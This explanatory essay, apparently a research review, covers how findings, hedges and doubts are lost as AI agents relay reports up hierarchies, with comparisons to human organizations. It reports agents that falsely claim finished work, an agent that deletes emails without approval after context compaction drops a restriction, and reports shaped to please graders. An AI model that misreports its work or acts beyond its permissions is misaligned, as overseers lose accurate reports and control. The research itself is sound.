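Weak arguments kept many more of their phrases when they appeared alone in a text. The weak argument that a controversial speaker could harm the university's reputation kept 38% of its phrases alone and 15% alongside three other arguments. The argument from free speech, a strong one, rose from 18% to 27% when it shared a text. Across all eight arguments, sharing a text lowered the share of phrases kept by 15 percentage points for the weak ones and three for the strong ones. With so few arguments, that overall difference could be due to chance, though several of the individual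 changes were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

A manager agent's job is to merge several reports into one, so findings always compete for space. Those that need some explanation would be most at risk. Unlike the conclusion "no safety-of-flight issue", the doubt about the Crater model needed explaining, because a listener couldn't see why it mattered without knowing what the model was for, what data it was based on and how large the foam was.

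### What human readers noticed

For each type of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people to read either the original or a version relayed through 100 agents and then rewritten for humans. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version, mainly because the answers were no longer in the text. Only 1% of them could name the councilman who had voted against the plan.

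People who read the sweetener texts found the relayed versions more credible. On a scale from 1 to 7, the credibility rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for the cautious text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for the bold one. Readers also thought the relayed versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. Part of this gain may reflect better prose, since the researchers had made the originals unusually timid or bold. The credibility and recall results come from different texts, so they do not show that the same readers trusted a text more while learning less from it.

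Readers rated the shortened library article lower than the original for providing enough information, 2.9 out of 7 compared with 3.5. People can sometimes tell that a text lacks information, but it is much harder to notice that a "possibly" is missing from a sentence that reads well without it.

The final rewriting for humans had a large effect on emotion. In a test with social media posts about leaving a job, a language model judged that 96% of anxious posts were still mainly anxious after 100 hops. After the rewriting, only 27% were, and 55% had become hopeful. The share of angry posts that were still mainly angry fell from 94% to 59%. These were personal posts, so the result may not hold for a worker's alarm about a contract. But it is still a reason to examine the last hop separately, since the agent that writes for the overseer may soften a warning that every agent below it passed on.

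### Uncertainty that never reaches the manager

If the words for doubt disappear from reports, an overseer could try to measure the doubt directly. Researchers have developed ways to estimate how unsure a language model is, for example from the probabilities it assigns to its own words or from how much its answers vary when asked the same question repeatedly. Software could estimate the top agent's uncertainty this way and warn the overseer when it is high.

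*Lost in Communication*, a 2026 experiment, tested whether uncertainty estimates carry over from one agent to the next. A worker agent answered a question, and a manager agent relayed the answer. The researchers applied four standard estimators to both agents, using three models with publicly available weights on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes or using tools. The manager's uncertainty was only weakly related to the worker's, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed. They call this vanishing uncertainty.

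This is likely because the two agents have different jobs. A worker guessing the length of a river may be very unsure of the number, but a manager relaying "1,200 kilometers" can be quite sure which words to write next because they are already in its input. The manager's low uncertainty reflects how easy the relaying is and is little evidence that the number is correct.

An overseer who measures only the top agent's confidence will miss doubts that began lower down. A developer could instead estimate the worker's uncertainty when it answers and attach that estimate to the finding, so that no manager has to put the uncertainty into words. This would help only if the estimate was good and each later agent kept it attached.

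### Asking for accuracy

How much information a chain loses also depends on the agents' instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reran a 2025 telephone game experiment by a different Liu and colleagues, in which 15 agents passed along a message in their own words. The 2025 instructions told them to do so "as accurately as possible". Without that request, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

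In another version, the researchers asked for messages that were "as inaccurate as possible". They found no statistically significant difference between these chains and the ones with no request for accuracy. But the estimate for this comparison was much less precise than for the other, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the accuracy request as a flaw because the paper is about whether AI agents can stand in for people in social experiments, and people who spread rumors receive no such request. For someone designing a reporting hierarchy, the same finding is encouraging, because one added phrase slowed the loss. It also suggests that the library article might have kept more details if the agents had been asked to be accurate as well as to share what was important.

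The rerun measured only similarity in overall meaning, though, and in the library chains that stayed fairly high while most of the tracked items disappeared. So the rerun doesn't show whether asking for accuracy protects hedges, sources and minority views. An instruction that names them might work better than a general one, but that would need testing.

### Why numbers travel well between people

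People also drop expressions of uncertainty and forget where a claim came from when they retell it, according to Ghafouri and Ferrara's review of earlier research. Emotional content tends to spread well among people, whereas the agents toned it down.

Numbers seem to survive well when people report up a hierarchy. Economists who study banks call facts such as a borrower's sales and debts hard information, which means much the same to anyone who reads it. A loan officer's impression that the owner is honest is soft information, which depends on who formed the impression. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (José Liberti and Atif Mian, 2009) examined loan decisions at a large bank. When more levels separated the person who gathered the information from the person who approved the loan, the decision relied less on subjective assessments and more on objective figures. The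 effect was weaker when the two people dealt with each other often.

Studies of how managers control their staff suggest the same pattern. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, distinguish behavior control (watching how people work) from output control (measuring what they produce). They found that managers use output measures when they need to give legitimate evidence of performance. Ouchi later analyzed questionnaires from 2,363 people in 215 departments and found that output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, while behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. He argued that this was because the best way to supervise people depends on local conditions. The study concerned control passing down a hierarchy, so it is only indirect evidence about reports going up.

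The AI chains do not necessarily contradict this. Half of the percentages in the library article disappeared within three hops, but sums of money and quantities were among the items most likely to survive, and grouping figures by type hides large differences between individual figures. Among people who read the relayed article, 88% correctly recalled how many residents supported the plan, but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create. The article contained four percentages. If the agents nearly always kept the headline figure of 62% support and dropped the other three, percentages as a group would show heavy losses even though the most prominent one survived. Similarly, the number of jobs could disappear even if most other quantities survived.

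Whether a detail survives may therefore depend more on its importance to the story than on whether it is a number. That would also help explain why numbers do well in firms. A sales manager knows that the head office wants the monthly sales figure, and if its space on the form is empty, someone will ask why. In the AI chain, no later agent was expecting the 27% figure for opposition to the library plan, so none could notice that it was missing. Another difference is that the human studies measured which information people used and how consistently managers applied controls, not whether a particular figure survived in a text.

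If numbers survive because they are expected, AI agents could benefit from that expectation too. A developer could give every report fixed fields for the figures that matter, and software could copy those figures upward without a model rewriting them, as the fixed rule did in Chu and Shen's product-matching task. Fields could also carry some soft information, such as how sure the worker is, what it could not open and who disagreed.

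The Columbia briefing shows the limits of relying on numbers alone. The slide included the engineers' most important doubt as hard information, giving the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. McCormack left this out of his summary, and none of the senior managers had been expecting a figure for how far the foam was outside the model's range.

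## Why summaries of summaries lose the most

Summarizing summaries became a standard way to handle very long texts after *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to whole novels. The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Each step was meant to make the text five to ten times shorter. Readers rated the final summaries lower than the individual steps because errors from every level ended up in them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. The researchers also expected the summaries to miss themes that build up slowly, such as love or resentment growing through many small details,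 because each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary.

### Eight lives or eight agents

That kind of loss is hard to measure in a novel, because nobody can list everything a good summary should contain. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games for which such a list exists. This is a different Liu from the one who simulated majority votes.

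Each game, or world, has hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has made one further move first. If the player does not complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. The screen doesn't explain these rules or state the goal. Each attempt is called a life, and its score is the highest of five progress marks the player reaches.

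The layout and starting values change from one life to the next, so a winning sequence of moves is useless in later lives. The rules stay the same and fit into 300 characters. The model that Liu used to check the worlds reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the designer's 300-character note and in 0.6% without it. If an agent with a note still fails, the note probably does not contain the rules.

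Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played one life. Each agent in the chain read a note of up to 300 characters from the previous agent and wrote a new one for the next. The single agent did better over the last four lives with all six models tested. GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 marks as a single agent and 4.12 in the chain, compared with 2.21 for an agent that knew nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.41 as a single agent and 3.77 in the chain.

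Between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience, depending on the model, was not passed on through the notes. The eighth agent in a chain did about as well as the single agent had by its fourth life, and worse than that with two of the weaker models.

### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: new agents keep taking over, the record of the past is cut to 300 characters, and each writer sees only the previous note and one life. Liu ran two more versions to separate the effects of these differences. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

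| What the player starts with | What the writer of the note could read | Average marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own history of all earlier lives | No note | 4.24 |
| The full record of other agents' earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every earlier life | 3.47 |
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the original agent. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, which is 70% of the total loss. For GPT-6 Astra, that share was 82%. Both models could therefore recover most of the loss without longer notes if the writer could read the record.

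Liu chose those ten worlds because the chain had done badly in them, which may make the remedy look better than it is. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks (61%) that GPT-6.1 Sol lost. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40%, even on its ten worst worlds. It lost about as much by compressing once, apparently because it was also worse at summarizing a full record.

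### Why instructions to the writer changed little

The agents were good at passing on conclusions but rarely reached new ones. Another model graded the notes rule by rule. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time. When a rule was missing, the next note added it only 14% of the time.

Suppose a player can work out what a lamp means only after seeing it in several states. The first agent sees the lamp blink, has no reason to think this matters, and uses its 300 characters for something else. The second agent sees the lamp go dim and does the same. No agent sees both observations, so none can work out the rule. An agent that read the full record could compare them.

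Instructions cannot supply observations an agent never received, which would explain why asking for a different kind of note hardly helped. On the ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose only from 1.65 to 1.98 when Liu told each agent to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one. It fell to 1.57 when agents had to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open. With room for 1,500 characters, agents told to record observations they could not explain scored 3.49, compared with 3.83 for agents given the plain instruction.

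The loss also depended on how hard the world was for the model. In the 13 worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two lives when it played alone, the chain lost 0.03 marks. It lost 0.62 in worlds solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the rest. In an easy world, there is nothing to hand over except the answer. When a model cannot learn a world even with its whole history, there is little to lose. The loss is therefore largest in worlds that a model can only just learn. The two strongest models lost most in worlds built around machines, like the one with the lamps. The four weaker models learned little in those worlds and lost most in worlds that were easy for the strongest two. The loss will therefore probably persist if developers give better models harder work.

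### From successors to managers

Each of Liu's agents took over from the one before it, and none merged reports from several others, so Liu's percentages do not apply directly to a reporting hierarchy. The closest match inside a hierarchy is a manager agent whose context window fills up during a long job. Its software replaces the older history with a summary, and may later condense that summary into another.

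Even one summary can drop an important instruction. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. The agent obeyed until its software summarized the conversation. The summary left out the restriction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. In one set of tests, agents kept at most 28.6% of such restrictions.

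Liu's explanation should also apply to managers who merge reports, though the percentages do not. The observations that reveal a rule are spread over several workers in a hierarchy, much as they are spread over several lives in the chain. Suppose twelve of the 500 contracts let a customer leave if the company changes owner, and each of the twelve goes to a different worker. Such clauses are common, so each worker might reasonably leave out the one it finds. No manager then learns that the twelve customers together provide half the company's revenue and could all leave after a sale.

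The manager has some advantages over Liu's agents. It reads several reports side by side and can send workers back with a question, although it needs some hint of the pattern to know what to ask. A three-level hierarchy also compresses its material fewer times than a chain of eight. I therefore don't expect the same rate of loss, but the same kind of finding should be at risk.

*BooookScore* (2023) compared two ways of summarizing whole books, merging separate summaries and updating a single running summary. Merging gave more coherent results but could lose detail, so there is little reason to think it loses less information than a chain does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train manager agents, describes two methods for combining workers' results. Both rely on summarization, which the survey calls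 "lossy and uncalibrated". It found no method in which the manager explicitly models how uncertain each worker's claims are.

### Losses before anyone writes a report

A worker can report only what its software lets it read. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) describes that software as a series of five boundaries that information must cross. The researchers measured four of these boundaries in their own system, whose agents search detailed logs of computer activity for the causes of faults.

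| Boundary | What can go wrong | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a tool to the model | The software cuts long results short | It cut 34% of 11,189 results |
| From reading to acting | A worker runs out of turns | 51% of 554 workers stopped exactly at the limit |
| From one turn to the next | The software drops old history, or pays to resend it | Keeping nearly twice as much history raised token use from 303,000 to 545,000 in a single comparison |
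| From a worker to the agent that decides | The worker passes on nothing | 98 of 554 workers did this |
| From one run to the next | The software keeps nothing | Not measured, because the researchers wanted independent runs |

The software cut each long result after a fixed number of characters, which removed whatever came last, even though the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. Among the results it cut, one list reached the model 99.3% of the time and another list in the same results 4.7% of the time. The agents correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of every 60 faults whose evidence was in the list that usually reached the model, and 0 to 24 of every 60 whose evidence was in the other.

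To test whether the cuts caused the errors, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the software and then put the fault back. The agent named the culprit in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired software and in all 15 with the cuts, but it made 28% more tool calls and ran nearly twice as many computations with the cuts. The culprit in these tests was the busiest process in the log, so the agent could find its name elsewhere. In a replay of a real system with a less conspicuous culprit, the agent succeeded in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired software and in none of 5 with the cuts. These runs are too few to show how much of the original accuracy gap came from the cuts.

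The 98 silent workers matter most for a hierarchy, because silence looks the same as finding nothing. Cut results are also easy to miss. Of seven agent frameworks the researchers examined, one keeps only the first 500 characters of some tool results, and another deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters.

### Whether the format of a message matters

Once a finding is in a message, a good model can pass it on almost perfectly. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short work briefs containing twelve facts each, such as who owned a task and when it was due. Six agents in turn received a brief and had to pass on all of it. Zeng compared five formats, including free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and JSON, a format with labeled fields.

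With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every format. Prose with the precise instruction kept all of them and used 26% fewer tokens than JSON. Having each agent analyze the brief before passing it on made the messages longer but barely changed accuracy.

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library experiment, agents had to share "the important parts", and two-thirds of the tracked items disappeared. The models and texts differed, but the contrast suggests that hops lose the most information when agents decide what to leave out.

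Format mattered much more with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. Prose with the precise instruction kept 96% of the facts after one hop and 82% after six. JSON kept 80% after one hop, because the model struggled to convert the brief into fields, but lost only five more percentage points over the next five hops. On these trends, JSON would overtake prose after nine or ten hops, more than most hierarchies have. Zeng advises developers to choose a format that suits the weakest model in the chain.

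None of the formats corrected mistakes. When Zeng replaced a task owner's name with a wrong one after the third hop, the wrong name remained at the end of 83% to 100% of chains. Agents would probably pass a manager's "minor termination risk" up the hierarchy just as reliably.

### Remedies and their costs

The table shows how much a manager in the contract example would have to read under several remedies.

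| What the manager reads | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Five reports, as before | 5,000 |
| Five reports with extracts of equal length | 10,000 |
| Five reports and one full contract | 15,000 |
| Five reports, each five times as long | 25,000 |
| The full records of five workers | At least 1,000,000 |

Writing summaries from the record worked best in Liu's experiment, but those records covered only a few lives of a small game. In the contract example, the records would fill the largest context window, and having one agent read them all would remove the reason for having workers. Liu points out that keeping records uses storage and takes no room in the next agent's context, but whoever writes the summary still has to read them. A developer could give this reading to a separate agent or limit it to the few findings that a decision depends on.

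In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested the same trade-off on real programming tasks. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had another agent, running one of three models, take over with either the files alone or the files and some account of the earlier work.

| What the successor received | Median length of first prompt, in characters | Solved by Qwen | Solved by Gemma | Solved by Devstral |
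| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files only | 7,200 | 46.4% | 42.5% | 34.3% |
| Files and full record | 87,000 | 52.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Files and free-form notes | 9,800 | 51.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Files and notes with fixed fields | 10,000 | 50.8% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The full record gave the best result with every model, though notes about a ninth as long came close with Qwen. Successors with the full record also used at least 50% fewer tokens in total than those with only the files, because they did not have to rediscover what the first agent had done.

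Longer reports are a practical substitute for the record. In the ordinary chain, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on its ten worst worlds rose from 1.65 to 3.83 when the character limit rose from 300 to 1,500. That was slightly above the 3.47 it scored with short notes written from the record. Liu suggests that longer notes have room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Doubling the limit to 3,000 characters brought no further gain. For a manager agent, reports five times as long would still take up less than 3% of a million-token context window. Reports to a human overseer are harder to lengthen because a person has less time to read.

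Workers can also attach passages copied from the source. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested this on court documents and novels, and is the closest experiment to a manager merging several reports. With the larger of the two models tested, book summaries scored 42.2 for how well their facts matched an expert's summary when the model merged intermediate summaries alone. The score rose to 45.6 when extracts accompanied those summaries and fell to 23.5 when extracts replaced them, because a passage describes one event at length and leaves less room for others. In a manual check of one novel, 73% of claims were correct with summaries and extracts, 59% with summaries alone and 49% with extracts alone. Automatic checks against the source text still tended to favor extracts alone, because those checks do not penalize omissions.

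Another option is to pass a short summary with a pointer to the full file. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), workers receive summaries of earlier results and can open the files behind them. In *ReasModel* (2026), each worker also writes an index of its files, and software records which program and inputs produced each one. A pointer adds almost nothing to read until someone opens the file, but agents often don't open it.

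In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents retrieve old tool results that the software had removed from view. In more than half of the setups, no agent retrieved any. Keeping the results available improved success in 15 comparisons with permanent deletion, reduced it in 14, and made no difference in three.

Agents may also open the wrong file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents a chemistry simulator that saved its report as a file. Three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about a tenth of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT models instead used a second file they had created themselves, which held the same results with more digits, and they often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. On the same simulation, GPT-5.2 was 9.4 percentage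 points less accurate when the report came as a file than when it appeared directly in its context. Telling agents to trust the report file almost eliminated the problem, but telling them to round correctly did not help.

Fixed fields make it harder for a worker to leave out something it already knows. The managers in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) must mark each result as resolved or unresolved and cite the evidence, and they list the remaining gaps if they run out of time. In the programming tasks, notes with fields for uncertainty and for what still needed checking did no better overall than free-form notes. The fields may therefore help a reader looking for doubts more than an agent finishing the job. A field for unread material could have preserved worker 11's remark about the annex, but the twelve change-of-owner clauses would still be missing because no worker had a reason to enter them.

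## Why people soften bad news for their superiors

People who report to a boss often have a motive for hiding doubts and minority views, which AI agents lose even without such a motive. An employee who mentions a problem may annoy the boss, embarrass a colleague or spoil their own chance of promotion. Psychologists, management researchers and economists have studied how these worries change the information that reaches the top, and some of their explanations could also apply to AI agents.

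### Bad news and bosses

People hesitate to pass on bad news even to someone who has no power over them. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970. Participants in an earlier study may have been trying to make a good impression, so Rosen and Tesser designed an experiment that ruled out influences such as a role relationship between the two people or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, calls the effect robust.

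People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even to strangers. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards containing good or bad news for the addressee on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the news was important, people returned more of the cards with good news than with bad news, except in Madrid. Whether the news was good or bad made no difference when it was unimportant.

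A hierarchy seems to strengthen this reluctance. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when they reported upward. In work by Read (1962) and by Roberts and O'Reilly (1974), employees appeared to filter their reports most when they wanted promotion and did not trust their supervisor, although the 2003 paper describes the evidence as inconsistent.

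Trust depends partly on how the boss behaves. Hubbell (2000), in *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?*, describes a 1986 study by Fulk and Mani, who found that subordinates withheld and distorted more information when their superiors withheld information from them. The finding doesn't show which behavior came first, because a boss who gets unreliable reports may also become less willing to share information.

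### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common issue was the poor performance of a colleague or superior, which 15 people mentioned. Fourteen had kept quiet about problems with how the organization worked. One man at a nonprofit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

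Twelve people feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on. Ten thought that speaking up would change nothing. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight worried about harming someone else. The sample is too small for the order to mean much. A boss who promised never to punish bad news would address only some of these reasons.

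Of the 34, 26 believed that their coworkers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Several reports of no problems from one department may therefore be weak evidence that all is well, just as matching votes are weak evidence when the workers casting them share the same blind spots.

These interviews cannot show how much bad news fails to reach superiors. The volunteers knew the study was about raising problems with them, and anyone who had kept quiet even once in several years on the job counted among the 34.

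### Ideas that middle managers stop

When a firm adds levels, economists expect middle managers to send more ideas up, while psychologists expect them to send fewer. In a 1986 model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, a middle manager can err by dropping a good idea or forwarding a bad one. Forwarding a doubtful idea is safer when more superiors will recheck it. Psychologists reason that with more superiors, a manager has more people to fear and less influence over the outcome.

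Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested this at a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees (*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, 2015). In 2006 the company invited all of them to submit ideas online. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether it was useful locally, across the company, both or neither. Managers handled local ideas with colleagues of their own rank but sent company-wide ideas to their superiors. If a manager judged an idea irrelevant, it went no further and nobody rechecked it.

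The researchers analyzed 9,765 ideas. After adjusting for features of each idea and its submitter, they compared 110 middle managers. Those in more hierarchical business units passed fewer ideas up. The researchers estimated that one extra manager at a unit's second-highest level would reduce the number by roughly 10%. Hierarchy had no visible effect on the same managers' decisions about local ideas, which they did not have to send to a superior.

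The study's weak point is that the company had only three main business units. Reitzig and Maciejovsky measured hierarchy and size for each unit, and three units are too few to separate the effects of hierarchy and size from other differences between the units. The result for local ideas makes some other explanations less likely, such as one unit having harsher reviewers. Endorsing a new product idea also differs from reporting bad news, though it carries a similar risk of looking foolish.

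Reitzig and Maciejovsky then ran an experiment in which 60 students played middle managers. In each round a student saw rough quality estimates for ten ideas, five of which were good. The student had 180 units of play money, could pay 30 to learn an idea's exact quality, and kept whatever was left. The student then chose which ideas to send to one or two superiors played by a computer. Everyone's pay rose when the organization avoided mistakes.

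After 20 rounds, the researchers introduced a fine for some students and a fee for others. The table shows how this affected the number of ideas the students sent up.

| Charge to the student | Average number of ideas sent up | Change when there were two superiors instead of one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.68 | +0.1 |
| 400 for each bad idea sent up | 5.43 | −0.1 |
| 200 for each idea sent up, good or bad | 4.40 | −2.0 |

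The fine was meant to represent fear of criticism, and the fee was meant to represent a lack of control, such as the trouble of answering superiors' questions about every idea. Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control matters far more. But students could avoid only the fine, by checking their ideas first. Different amounts might also have changed the ranking, and losing play money poorly represents fear of a real boss.

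The experiment does show how silence at one level can cause silence below it. In the researchers' simulations, the fee made the first superior unwilling to send anything to the second. The student then had little reason to pay to send ideas to someone who would not pass them on. The student's position resembles that of the ten employees who told Milliken and colleagues that speaking up was pointless.

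### When the people below are wrong

Subordinates may also give a superior a false picture because they believe it themselves. Rogger and Somani (2018), in *Hierarchy and Information*, surveyed 1,831 officials in 382 organizations across the three levels of Ethiopia's government. They asked about basic facts the officials' work depended on, such as their district's population or the number of children in school, and compared the answers with census and other official data.

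Only 22% of the officials' population estimates were within 20% of the census figure, and half the officials were off by more than 50%. Officials did no better on questions that were their main responsibility, such as education questions for education officials. On those questions, 62% made errors of at least half the true value, compared with 49% across all subjects.

If officials allocated funds using their own estimates of district populations, a district at the 75th percentile of their errors would receive 30% more than its actual population justified.

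Officials with more practical control over their tasks gave more accurate answers. District officials were closer to the facts, but in the organizations with the weakest monitoring they knew no more than their colleagues in central government. Rogger and Somani relate this to the theory that officials have little reason to collect information if a superior may overrule them or a colleague may collect it instead.

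The researchers also gave a random group of officials a briefing in the style of an ordinary government circular. These officials made errors only 0.28 standard deviations smaller than those who did not receive it, even though the briefing contained all the facts the survey asked about. The entire improvement came from organizations with below-average management practices, apparently because better-run organizations already gave their officials a reason to find things out.

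The survey measured what officials believed and did not track what they reported to their superiors. It therefore shows what information a hierarchy would have if everyone reported honestly. Encouraging these officials to speak frankly would only have led them to report their mistaken beliefs more accurately. Frankness would likewise not help a worker agent whose software had cut off the evidence.

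### Why a report may have to be vague

Reports can be uninformative even when the sender isn't afraid. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot check. They showed that when the sender and receiver want different things, the sender can convey only rough information.

Suppose the risk in a contract is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only a subordinate knows the number. The boss reads the subordinate's report and chooses how strongly to respond, also from 0 to 100. The boss wants the response to equal the risk. The subordinate wants it to be 10 points below the risk, perhaps because a strong response creates extra work. Each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual response and the one they want, and both know what the other wants.

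Exact reports are unreliable here because, if the boss believed them, the subordinate would report a risk of 70 as 60. A boss who expected this would add 10 points, and the subordinate would then subtract more.

A report of "low" or "high" can work, as long as the dividing line is in the right place. Call it c. The boss answers each word with the middle of the range it covers, which is c/2 for "low" and (c + 100)/2 for "high". When the risk is exactly c, the subordinate's preferred response must lie halfway between those two answers:

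c − 10 = ½ [c/2 + (c + 100)/2]

The solution is c = 70. The boss responds with 35 to "low" and 85 to "high". At a risk of 70, the subordinate wants a response of 60, which is equally far from both. At any lower risk they prefer 35, and at any higher risk they prefer 85, so they have no reason to lie.

The word "low" now covers every risk from 0 to 70. More categories would be useful, but N categories can work only if 2N(N − 1) times the gap between what the two sides want is less than 100.

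| Gap between what the two want | Largest number of categories that can work |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 7 |
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the report is worthless |

Both sides lose from this. With a gap of 10, the boss's response misses the true risk by 14.5 points on average, compared with 25 if there were no report. It misses what the subordinate wants by 16.5 points, but would miss by only 10 if the subordinate could credibly promise to report exact numbers.

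The boss in this model is not misled by a report of "low" because they know the range of values it can cover. Real superiors often don't know this, which is the danger of uncertainty absorption. A boss who takes "low" at face value would do worse than the model predicts.

### What a middle manager adds or removes

Suppose the subordinate reports to a middle manager, who reports to a director. The director wants the response to equal the risk, as the boss did before, but the manager wants it 40 points lower. When the subordinate reports "high", the manager knows the risk averages 85 and wants a response of 45. That is closer to 35 than to 85, so the manager reports "low". The director therefore never hears "high" and, knowing why, ignores the report and always responds with 50.

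A manager who wanted the response only 20 points lower would pass on either word honestly. On hearing "high", they would want 65, which is closer to 85 than to 35. In this example, the same is true of any manager who wants a response less than 25 points below the one the director wants. A long chain of such managers would lose no information beyond what the subordinate had already left out.

This differs from the garbled relays in Williamson's model, where every extra level does more damage. *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (2013), by Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada, proves that if nobody in such a chain chooses messages at random, intermediaries can't make communication more informative than direct talk, and their order doesn't matter. When intermediaries do randomize, they can sometimes improve communication.

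For example, suppose the subordinate wants the response 30 points lower than the director does, so reports sent straight to the director would be worthless. The middle manager is more cautious than the director and wants the response 10 points higher. When reports go through the manager, the subordinate reports "high" only if the risk is above 80. The manager passes on every "high" and changes 37.5% of the "low" reports to "high".

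Because of these false alarms, the director responds to "high" with 60 instead of 90. The response to "low" is 40. When the risk is 80, the subordinate wants a response of 50, exactly halfway between the two, and so is willing to use both words honestly. The manager is also willing to use both, because on hearing "low" they know the risk averages 40 and want a response of 50, which makes the two words equally good.

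The director gains slightly, because the average squared error is 12% lower than with no information. Few organizations would deliberately hire a manager to raise false alarms, but the example shows why reacting strongly to every warning can backfire, since people who expect an overreaction have a reason to keep quiet.

### Which explanations could apply to AI agents

A worker agent has no job to lose and no colleagues to offend, so studies of ambition and fear in people are a poor basis for predicting what it will report. Softened language also does not prove that an agent has a motive. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, the agent that made anxious posts hopeful gained nothing by it. Models may simply have learned to sound reassuring from human writing.

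Crawford and Sobel's argument can apply to a sender without emotions, but only if the sender's choice of report serves an aim that the receiver does not share. Training could create such an aim. If the person or program that scores a model sees only its reports, and gives higher scores to reports of success, the model may learn to write reports that look good. There would also need to be evidence that the model carries this habit into reports to a manager agent.

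If it did, extra layers might do less harm than expected. Agents built from the same model would probably have about the same bias, and in the cheap-talk model a manager who shares the worker's bias passes on whatever the worker reports. Most of the damage from bad incentives would then occur in the first report, though losses from shortening and rewording would still build up at later hops.

The assumption that nobody can check the message is weaker for software agents than for people. No company stores everything an employee saw before writing a memo, but an agent leaves a record of what it saw. In practice, the assumption holds for agents only if nobody compares the report with that record.

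A developer could test for this effect directly by giving a worker agent the same record several times and changing only the description of the reader. If a failed step appeared in reports to a neutral reader but disappeared when the worker was told that its manager rewards finished work, that would be strong evidence that the worker adapts its reports to please the reader. If the reports stayed the same, the worker could still have learned in training to play down failures for every reader.

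## When agents report work they did not do

AI agents often report that work is finished when their own records show it isn't, even when nobody has promised them a reward for good news. In a reporting hierarchy, this can do more harm than an omission, because a reader who believes the work is complete has no reason to look further.

To call a false completion claim a lie, a checker would need evidence that the agent had access to the truth and meant to hide it. Most of the figures below count false or misleading reports whatever their cause.

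### Reviews of files that no agent opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents tell the truth about long tasks that they could have finished. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of a cloud computing setup (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two are vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 documents.

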